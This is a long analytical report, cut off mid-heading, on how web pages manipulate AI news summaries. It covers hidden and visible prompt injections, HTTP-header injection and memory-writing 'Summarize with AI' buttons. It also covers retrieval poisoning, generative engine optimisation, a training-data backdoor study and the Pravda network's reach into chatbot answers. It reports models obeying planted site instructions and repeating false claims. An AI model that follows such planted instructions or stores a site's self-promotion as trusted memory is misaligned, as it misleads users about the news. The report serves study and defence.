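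Two of the twelve other cases resemble what a news manipulator might try. A site posing as a well-known betting company had a visible line in its footer presenting it as the only trusted source, and a spa in Costa Rica had hidden instructions asking for a glowing review with no criticism. The most common intent Unit 42 recorded was to make the model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6%. The report doesn't say how many pages were searched, so it can't show how common planted instructions are.

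Unit 42 also found that 37.8% of instructions were visible. When Khodayari and colleagues checked in January 2026, only about 5% of the instructions they had found in the body of a page were visible, and about a third had disappeared. The two groups collected their pages in different ways, and neither set is a random sample of attacks. Operators should probably not assume that a planted instruction will be hidden.

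More recently, Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined the headers of 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, for the security company Signals Corps. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems, 7,271 were just pointing them to another file or service. Only 30 sites tried to inject instructions, 22 of them as pranks. A week later, the same company reported finding two injection attempts among 113,457 sites with an llms.txt file, which a site publishes for AI systems to read.

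Andrews also ran a small test on three of Anthropic's Claude models in October 2026. The models ignored instructions in headers by default, but when the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs. A news tool whose prompt tells the model to respect publishers' notes on a page could be vulnerable in the same way.

Mascellino reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. The attack needs an agent that can spend money, and news summarisers normally can't.

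### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that, when a reader clicked them, sent the AI assistant other instructions along with the request for a summary. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to change what the assistant would remember.

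The method relies on ordinary web links, which can carry extra text that most major assistants copy into the box where the user types. A company can therefore put a button on its website that opens ChatGPT or Copilot with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the article, as the reader expects, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants have a memory that keeps facts and preferences from one conversation to the next, and the assistant may save the company's claim there as though the user had asked it to.

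Marking web text as untrusted gives little protection here, because the instruction arrives as the user's own message. The instruction also lasts longer than one on a web page. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that an assistant's software gives saved memories to the model as trusted context, so a planted entry can affect every later request that retrieves it. In an example from *MemoryDojo* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, an instruction about email that was stored during the first session was still at the top of the memory given to the model before the twentieth session.

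Suppose a campaign group that opposes the Eastmere bridge repairs runs a local news site with one of these buttons. A reader clicks it and gets a fair summary of one article, while the assistant saves a note that the site is the most reliable source on Eastmere. Three weeks later, the reader asks for the latest on the bridge. The saved note enters the prompt along with the search results, and the model may search the group's site first, cite it more prominently, or prefer its account to the Courier's where the two conflict. This can happen even if none of the pages the assistant reads that day contains a planted instruction.

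Microsoft gives a similar hypothetical example, in which someone asks for the day's top stories and gets one outlet's headlines and framing but believes the overview is balanced. The closest case in Microsoft's collection is a financial blog's instruction that the assistant treat the blog as its main source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. Nobody seems to have tested how much a saved preference changes real news summaries.

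Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot. Its search covered only links sent by email, so the true number of companies is probably higher than 31. All 31 companies were real businesses. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for adding the buttons to a site, so a marketing department needs no particular skill to try it.

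Instructions on a page can also target an assistant's memory without a special button. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes pages that tell the assistant to save a supposed user preference when it reads them during another task. In another version, the assistant summarises the document and asks the user a question, and the save happens only if the user answers "yes" or "sure".

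A button reaches fewer people than an instruction on a web page because it affects only those who click it. For them, the effect may last until they delete the memory it added. Most assistants let users view their saved memories, but someone who doesn't know that a button added one has little reason to look.

### What the searches miss

A crawl misses any instruction on a site that uses cloaking to send Common Crawl a clean page. Some sites can already tell Common Crawl's crawler apart from a person. In the data that Andrews examined, 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. The headers don't show whether those sites sent it different text.

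Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login or block crawlers. This is a serious gap for news, since a stranger without a website can still put text into a summariser's prompt by writing a post that it reads. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study. The searches don't check images either, so they would miss an instruction in a picture that a model can read.

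Most of what researchers know concerns English. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their search phrases may miss instructions in other languages, and Google says the archive it used covers the English-speaking web. But the page selling military glasses repeated its instructions in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, in case a filter blocked the English version.

The monthly crawls could also miss a page that is made for a single news event, reaches a few thousand summaries and disappears before the next crawl.

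The largest gap in the data may be instructions with unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tried to override the model's task, but many of their search phrases were orders to do exactly that. The search would probably miss a polite note asking for a slight change of emphasis. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound. They add that an AI classifier might find subtler cases, but its results would need a great deal of manual checking because planted instructions are so rare. The compliance test has the same limit because its 100 instructions came from the same collection. It measured how often models obey conspicuous commands, and nobody has a comparable figure for subtle ones on the live web.

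## How can a page mislead a summary without giving it any instruction?

Retrieval poisoning, such as the ferry company's false article about the Eastmere bridge, works only if the search returns the article and the model uses the article's claim in its answer.

### Two conditions for success

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the two:

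P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted given retrieved)

Because the two terms are multiplied, an attack fails if either is close to zero. To test this, Zou and colleagues used three large stores of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one from web pages, with 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages each. For each store, they picked 100 factual questions, chose a wrong answer to each, and had GPT-4 write five short passages supporting it. They put the question at the start of each passage and added the passages to the store. A retriever, which converts texts into lists of numbers, then found the five passages whose lists were closest to the question's and passed them to an LLM. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three stores. The seven other models each gave it to at least 88%.

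The researchers also tested the two halves of the passage, the question and the false statements, separately. On one of the Wikipedia stores, the retriever picked every passage that contained only the question, but PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer just 3% of the time. With only the false statements, the retriever picked slightly fewer than half of the passages, but PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time. An attacker can't know how readers will word a question, but the full passages still worked 79% to 93% of the time after GPT-4 reworded the questions.

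In most of these runs, false passages filled nearly all five places, which would rarely happen in a news search. Zou and colleagues therefore varied how many of the five were false. For the store of web pages, PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 44% of the time with one false passage, 65% with two, 84% with three, 93% with four and 99% with five. This rise is fairly gradual, whereas *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the method as effective only when false passages outnumber correct ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the remaining passages didn't always answer the question. Even with no attack, the system answered only 70% to 83% of questions correctly.

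We can use these figures to compare two stories. Suppose one false article claims that a national rail strike is over, and several false articles claim that the Eastmere bridge will stay shut for two years. Hundreds of newspapers cover the strike, but only the Courier covers the bridge. In the table, the chances of retrieval are invented, but Zou and colleagues measured the chances of adoption for web pages.

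| | National rail strike | Eastmere bridge |
|---|---|---|
| False articles among the five retrieved | 1 | 4 |
| P(retrieved) | 5% | 80% |
| P(adopted given retrieved) | 44% | 93% |
| P(success) | 2.2% | 74% |

The claim about the bridge is about 34 times as likely to succeed as the claim about the strike, mostly because few other articles compete with the false ones for the five places. The real difference may be larger, since the other four articles about the strike would probably all contradict the false one. The adoption figures are only a rough guide, because PaLM 2 dates from 2023. The researchers also put their passages directly into the store, so the passages didn't have to be found by a crawler or get past a spam filter.

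### What makes a model use a claim

A false article in the prompt usually has to compete with others. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this with disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They collected paragraphs from real websites, gave a model one paragraph for each side, and recorded its answer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supported.

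Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a sentence stating which question the text was about raised the win rate, even though it added no evidence. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered it. The five models were older ones, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. Wan and colleagues told them to use only the text provided and left out the web addresses and publication dates, so the models couldn't consider a publisher's reputation.

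Website owners have an honest reason to study the same problem, because they want AI answers to mention their pages. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named this practice generative engine optimisation. For each test question, they took the top five Google results, had an LLM rewrite one, and asked GPT-3.5 to answer from all five. They then measured how much of the answer cited the rewritten page, giving more weight to sentences near the start. An unchanged page scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a gain of about 40%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7.

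Adding references also raised the score, to 24.6. This need not contradict Wan and colleagues, who measured whether the model's answer agreed with a page, not how much of the answer the page took up.

Later research casts doubt on how well these methods work for news. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) retested several of them in *C-SEO Bench* on six kinds of content, including 294 questions about news events with about eight articles each. They checked whether a rewritten page appeared earlier among the answer's citations. Most methods had little effect, while moving a page higher in the list given to the model worked much better. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more pages used the same method. Someone trying to manipulate news summaries might therefore gain more from improving a page's search ranking than from changing its style.

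Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested the live services Bing Copilot and Perplexity with 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news. Most of their attacks used hidden instructions, but in some cases greeting the search engine by name and praising the product was enough. One attack with hidden instructions raised the rate at which Bing recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, about the same as for cameras from real brands such as Nikon. The researchers also had models choose between add-ons that supplied news. Calling an add-on the best source of news didn't make models more likely to choose it, but wildly exaggerated claims about it or its competitors did.

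Planted text also worked better when it matched the user's wording. When the user asked for the best camera, text calling a product the best camera to buy made it the only product in the answer 36% of the time, compared with at most 9% for other requests. When several pages used such attacks at once, all of them did worse, and one model often refused to recommend anything. In most tests, Nestaas and colleagues told the services to search the researchers' own site, so the pages didn't have to compete with other sites to appear in the results.

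All these models are now out of date, but wording still has a large effect on current ones. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, all describing the same product at almost the same price. One page used plain text, and each of the others had been revised with a different GEO method. The researchers gave the addresses to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking. CORE, a method that revises a text repeatedly after seeing how AI systems rank it, came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. The rate expected by chance was about 17%.

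Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly rather than opening the pages, ranked the CORE version lowest on average and most often put the plain text first. Text tuned for some models can therefore rank poorly with another. The order of the addresses also affected the ranking. On ChatGPT, CORE came first for 73.8% of brands with one fixed order and 93.8% with the reverse.

Since Kong and colleagues supplied the addresses, their experiment tests only the second half of the formula. It also tests a choice between equal products, whereas a false news article has to compete with articles that contradict it. But one of their side results is relevant to news. Adding statistics, a technique meant to make honest pages more visible, can fill them with made-up figures. An automated check for numbers that the product's specifications didn't support flagged all 80 descriptions rewritten with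 this technique.

### A test of both conditions on live services

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested retrieval and adoption together by publishing articles and waiting for AI search services to find them. In March 2026 they asked ten Chinese and Western services the same questions and recorded which sites the answers cited. Many of these sites let ordinary users post. The researchers tried to open accounts on 22 publishing platforms and found low or medium barriers to both joining and posting on 15 of them.

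In April they published 27 articles, covering three topics on nine platforms that the services often cited. Each article contained markers, distinctive phrases or figures that had not appeared in any earlier answer. A citation showed that a service had found an article, and a marker in the answer showed that it had used the article's content. The percentages below cover only answers from the day a service first cited one of the articles.

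| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a widely discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the full week, including the days before any citation, 17.5% of the 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. These lower figures are a better guide to an attacker's overall chances.

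The results fit the two-part formula. When the researchers' articles were the only material on a subject, the services found them more often and were more likely to repeat their claims. Answers with a marker were about half as common as answers with a citation for the invented concept, and less than a fifth as common for the widely discussed subject. Liu and colleagues caution that the three topics also involved different kinds of questions, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

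For the invented concept, a marker appeared in 65.7% of answers from the Chinese chatbot Doubao, 10.0% from ChatGPT and 6.1% from Google's AI search. Perplexity cited the articles in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated a marker. Counting citations alone would therefore exaggerate how often an attacker changes the answer.

Results were similar for ten more invented subjects with three posts each. Nine of the subjects produced at least one citation or marker. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% had a citation and 28.8% had a marker.

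The choice of platform made a large difference. In all five comparisons of matched articles about little-known places, the article on a frequently cited platform appeared in answers first. The best result for a rarely cited platform took 20 posts. Forty posts on a WordPress blog the researchers hosted themselves produced no citations within a week. Someone trying to plant a false story may therefore do better with an account on a frequently cited platform than with a new website.

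Removing an article doesn't solve the problem immediately. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao and several other services still cited some of them over the next four days. A false report about a vote or a share price could do most of its damage in that time.

### Data voids and breaking news

In 2018, Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd used the term data void for a search topic on which little reliable material exists. Whoever publishes first on such a topic can fill the results, because a search engine can rank only the pages it has. One of their examples was Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for until a mass shooting there in November 2017.

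Breaking news creates data voids because people start searching before reporters have established what happened. An event can turn an unknown village, a suspect's name or a new phrase into a popular search within minutes. The index may then contain only old pages about the place and some early guesses about the event. Someone inventing a story can publish it immediately, while a cautious newspaper is still waiting for confirmation.

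An LLM's training data doesn't cover events that happened after its training ended. *SafeSearch* (2025), a system for testing AI search agents, bases its test cases on the time between the end of a model's training and the event in the question. A model can compare a false claim about an older event with what it learned in training, but for an event from this morning it has only the search results, so a false page is harder to recognise.

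Newspapers usually fill the void around a major story quickly, so an attacker's page may come too late. In Liu and colleagues' main test, the services took from one day to more than five days to cite a new article. But in a separate trial, Doubao cited a new post about an invented research method within an hour. Local stories may be easier targets, because the Courier might be the only paper to write about the bridge for weeks.

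Fake online shops provide some evidence that smaller subjects are more exposed on the live web. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Shops that Podqi considered risky appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. In 57% of the answers that included a risky shop, the chatbot recommended it. Smaller brands seemed to be affected most. Unlike the experiments, this test found pages that other people had put on the web for their own purposes, but it didn't show whether they wrote them with AI systems in mind.

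### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026 a BBC journalist, Thomas Germain, created a story in a data void to see what chatbots would do with it. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the list on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist. The list also included invented reporters and several real ones who had agreed to take part.

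Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking when asked about the subject, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. He also made up a list of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping, and chatbots repeated that too.

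Germain's topic was very easy to take over. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for it was a flat line. With no competing page, Germain's was very likely to be retrieved, and nothing in the prompt would have contradicted it. His title also closely matched the question that he and others then asked, and that kind of match helped in the studies by Wan and Nestaas.

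The result still looks surprising, given that no service cited any of the 40 WordPress posts. Germain's site may have had an advantage because he was an established journalist, and other sites had probably linked to it for years. An unknown writer with a new site might have had to wait longer or publish somewhere else.

Google responded that the ranking systems behind its AI search keep results "99% spam-free" and that it was working to stop people from gaming them. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt covert attempts to influence its tools. On 24 February, The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. A day later, an anonymous reader posted an answer from Grok in the comments under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*. The answer described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and his page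 as deliberately fake.

One reader's report is weak evidence, but the change it describes makes sense. By then the BBC article and the coverage that followed had given search engines accurate pages to retrieve, so the subject was no longer a data void. Most false claims aren't corrected this way, because the people who plant them don't publish an explanation of how they did it.

### How copying creates false agreement

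An attacker can also benefit when other sites copy a false article. Suppose the aggregator copies the ferry company's false article and a content farm rewrites it. A search may then return three articles saying the bridge will be shut for two years and only one, from the Courier, saying eleven weeks. All three false articles share one source, but a model may treat them as independent reports. In Zou and colleagues' test on web pages, using three false passages instead of one raised the attack's success rate from 44% to 84%.

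Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent. If three reporters each check a fact separately and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of them copy the third, the chance that all three are wrong is still 10%. In ordinary journalism, hundreds of newspapers may print one news agency's report. A summariser that counts websites will overestimate the support for that report even if nobody intended to mislead it.

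Software can remove exact duplicates fairly easily, but rewritten copies are much harder to recognise. When Zou and colleagues filtered out identical passages, their attack's success rates didn't change, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. A content farm can use an LLM to reword copies of an article in the same way.

Someone who wants to create false agreement can publish the same claim in many places themselves. The Pravda network, for example, spreads pro-Russian material across many sites. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) uses a similar approach to test AI research tools. The test documents, which include forum posts and academic papers, are attributed to various invented institutions but all repeat the same false conclusion and figures. A reader who saw them together might think several groups had reached the same result independently.

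Liu and colleagues measured how citations change when an attacker publishes more articles on one platform. A single article about an invented subject on Sohu, a Chinese news and blogging platform, produced 24 citations across the ten services. Twenty articles about another invented subject produced 128, about five times as many, though some of the increase may be due to the difference in subject. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of these articles.

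### The slower route through training data

A false page can also become part of the data used to train a model. In the hot-dog case, the chatbots found the page through search, although the title of Schneier's post suggests it was in their training data. Their answers appeared within a day, and developers don't retrain their models that quickly.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in an LLM. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Here, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. The same number of documents worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones were trained on far more text. Many researchers had previously assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which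 would be impractical for a large model.

The experiment didn't test whether 250 documents could outweigh accurate news coverage in the training data. The trigger was a phrase with no established meaning for the model, so the documents had little to compete with. A false claim about a well-known event would have to compete with thousands of accurate articles. It might be easier to plant a claim about an obscure person or place, since fewer accurate articles would contradict it.

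Timing also limits this route. Training ends months before most people use a model, so text planted in the training data can't describe this week's strike or election result. It could affect answers about older events, especially if the model answers from memory without searching. But the attacker would have to publish long in advance, hope the documents pass the developer's data filters, and wait for a new model's release to see any effect. With retrieval poisoning, the attacker can check the answer the next day and rewrite the page if it hasn't worked.

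## Does state propaganda reach AI answers about the news?

A government can publish far more pages than a journalist with a personal website, and can keep doing so for years. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Chatbots have cited its articles, sometimes as proof of false claims. Researchers disagree about whether the network's operators intended this and about how often it happens. In two tests from early 2025, chatbots repeated such claims in 33% and 5% of answers.

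### How the network works

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign influence campaigns, exposed the network in February 2024. Investigators have linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to *The Pravda Network*, a dashboard that tracks the sites. The dashboard belongs to the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

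The Pravda network's sites have no reporters. Software copies items from Russian state media, such as RT and TASS, and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or subjects. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that in early February 2026, more than twenty of the sites claimed without evidence that President Zelenskyy had described a "catastrophic" front line to Belgium's prime minister. A summariser could mistake these copies for independent reports.

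The most widely quoted figure for the network's size, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) by the American Sunlight Project, an American non-profit. The project counted the articles on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours and scaled up the average. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the 2,134 articles in the sample. The sample also left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days. The estimate is therefore very rough and, as the project noted, probably too low.

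The dashboard gives a better figure because it counts articles directly. It had recorded 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro russia pravda network* later put the total at more than 5.8 million.

Hardly anyone reads these articles on the network's own sites. The American Sunlight Project found that the US site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds each. The median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight subscribers. The sites had no search box, photos overlapped the text, and machine translation had turned BRICS, the group of emerging economies, into "BRIKS".

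### Was it built to influence AI?

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably aimed at crawlers, because it published so much and did so little to attract readers. It called this LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk to change what LLMs say, through retrieval or training data. It also noted that the network used SEO, and said the sites first appeared a few months after ChatGPT.

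The project presented this as the most likely explanation and gave two others that could also be true. The operators might want to fill the web with their material so that people find it and other sites link to it. They might also want readers to see the same claim in several places, because people tend to believe what they have heard before. Some evidence suggests that the links are spreading. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, most of them in Russian or Ukrainian.

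The evidence for grooming is circumstantial. SEO also helps a site reach people who use search engines, and a low-budget automated operation would probably have ugly pages whatever its purpose. The argument from timing is weak because the project dates the network's creation to February 2023, but a footnote in the same report gives early 2022, well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, was much more certain. It said in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that it had confirmed the network was deliberately infiltrating chatbots. It partly based this on a January 2025 speech in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who now produces propaganda there. Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan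 is known for a different network, so the speech shows that someone in Russian propaganda had the idea but doesn't show that TigerWeb was acting on it.

Israel, like Russia, is under suspicion. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes an Israeli-funded website, presented as an American think tank, that published about a hundred reports in nine days as part of a reported effort to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. The article includes no measurement of whether the effort worked.

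### From web archives to training data

Some Pravda articles have reached Common Crawl, which many AI developers use for training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 pages from the English-language site there by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in a single crawl, they would have made up about one page in 50,000. Their share of the pages on a narrow subject, such as alleged American weapons laboratories in Ukraine, could be much larger.

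A page in Common Crawl's archive may never reach a model, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality text before training. DFRLab looked for signs of memorisation in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving it the opening sentences of articles and checking whether it could continue them word for word. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about the alleged laboratories almost exactly. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

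The test couldn't cover the Pravda network because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab concluded that LLM training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence supports this for RT, but for the Pravda network it shows only that the articles are in an archive that developers may use for training.

The audit also showed that such an effort can depend heavily on web design. Many sites in Glassbridge, a Chinese propaganda network, load their articles with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. DFRLab checked several of the archived pages and found no article text in them.

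### NewsGuard's audits, 2024 to 2026

NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites and data on false claims to customers including companies that want to improve their AI models' answers (NewsGuard, 2025). It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots repeat falsehoods. Sadeghi (2024) disclosed in *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* that Microsoft licenses NewsGuard's data for Copilot, one of the chatbots in the audits.

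In each audit, analysts choose claims from NewsGuard's catalogue of provably false stories and write three prompts about each claim. An innocent prompt asks neutrally whether the claim is true. A leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A malign prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce propaganda, for example by asking for a news article based on the claim.

In 2024, Sadeghi tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4, Gemini and Claude, on 19 false stories from Dougan's network of 167 websites, which posed as local news outlets under names such as the *Flagstaff Post*. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a story as fact and 29 repeated it with a warning, together 31.75%. Another 245 debunked the story, and 144 didn't answer the question. Several chatbots repeated as fact a story about an invented Secret Service agent who had supposedly found a wiretap at Donald Trump's home,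 and cited the fake newspapers as their sources.

The malign prompts tested whether chatbots would write false stories on request, which is a real problem but a different one from repeating propaganda found on the web. When Sadeghi asked for an article about an invented whistleblower, eight of the ten chatbots wrote one. The prompt had already supplied the story, so a chatbot could do this without any exposure to Dougan's sites.

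In March 2025, NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, on 15 false claims the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claims, 48.22% debunked them, and 18.22% gave no real answer. When NewsGuard asked why Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise. Zelenskyy had not banned the app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

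Only 56 of the 450 answers in this audit linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those were debunking it, so the audit doesn't prove that the network changed a third of the answers, as is often claimed. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, and at least 95 of them didn't link to the network. Two of the chatbots don't show sources, which may explain some of the missing links. The network also copies everything it publishes, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original Russian outlet.

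NewsGuard also audited chatbots each month on false claims in the news, including claims about health and companies as well as foreign propaganda, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that the share of answers repeating such claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, when the chatbots included ChatGPT-5. The share of questions left unanswered fell from 31% to zero over the same period. NewsGuard attributed the changes to chatbots gaining web search and no longer declining questions, but often treating unreliable pages as credible.

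The other available monthly figures make the trend less clear. The table's figures for the first monitor come from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, the June 2025 figures from Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), and the July figures from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No real answer | Debunked it |
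|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Non-answers had almost disappeared by July 2025, which fits NewsGuard's explanation. But the share of false answers went up and down, and a comparison ending in July would have shown a rise of only two percentage points, from 18% to 20%. As chatbots stopped declining questions, they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and the share of debunks rose from 51% to 65% over the full year.

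Part of the variation probably comes from the small number of claims. The August 2025 audit used ten claims with three prompts each, so each chatbot's score was based on 30 answers, and one unusually convincing hoax could move the average by several points. That month, 57% of answers from Inflection's Pi contained a false claim, compared with 40% for ChatGPT, 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude, according to Desmarais in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* Six chatbots repeated a fabricated report that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and several linked to Pravda sites.

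In the most recent of these audits to compare languages, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims. In the audit's main figures, which cover the innocent and leading prompts but not the malign ones, the chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. When asked in English, for example, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin it said they had and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

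The subject mattered even more than the language. The chatbots repeated 35% of claims about Taiwan and 20% of claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media fill the gap. A government that controls most of the reporting in a language also controls most of what a search in that language can return, so it can influence chatbots' answers without a secret network.

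The 24% can't be compared directly with the 35% from August 2025 because the prompts and subjects were different. The systems also varied in age. Lin and Blachez list ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2, which was already in use in early 2025, and ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-6.

### Why another study found 5%

A few weeks after the Pravda audit, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots on similar claims and found a much smaller problem. They published the results in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review* as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, using four separate sessions of each in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, and only four did both.

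Gemini's error rate of 13.5% in each city implies that it gave 14 of the 21 false answers, yet it never cited a Pravda site. It may have relied on other websites or its training data, or it may have guessed. A false answer that matches a Pravda story is therefore weak evidence that the Pravda network caused the error.

The researchers took five questions from NewsGuard's audit, wrote three about well-known claims that the press had widely debunked, and wrote five about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They list the citations for each question in an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

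| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of grooming and concluded that the problem was data voids. They argued that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared for every kind of question.

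That argument works better against grooming through training data than against retrieval poisoning. Retrieval poisoning works best in data voids, so a deliberate campaign could produce the same table. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) connects the two explanations by describing LLM grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this but think it unlikely here, because the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. This is a reasonable point about intent, but a reader who asks about a topic in one of these voids will get the same answer whether or not anyone targeted it deliberately.

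The study's effective sample is also smaller than 416 answers, because most chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time they were asked a question. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight sessions for three of the questions. The 34 citations come from five chatbot-question pairs, four of them involving Copilot. A different search engine or set of obscure claims could have given a very different total.

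### What explains the gap

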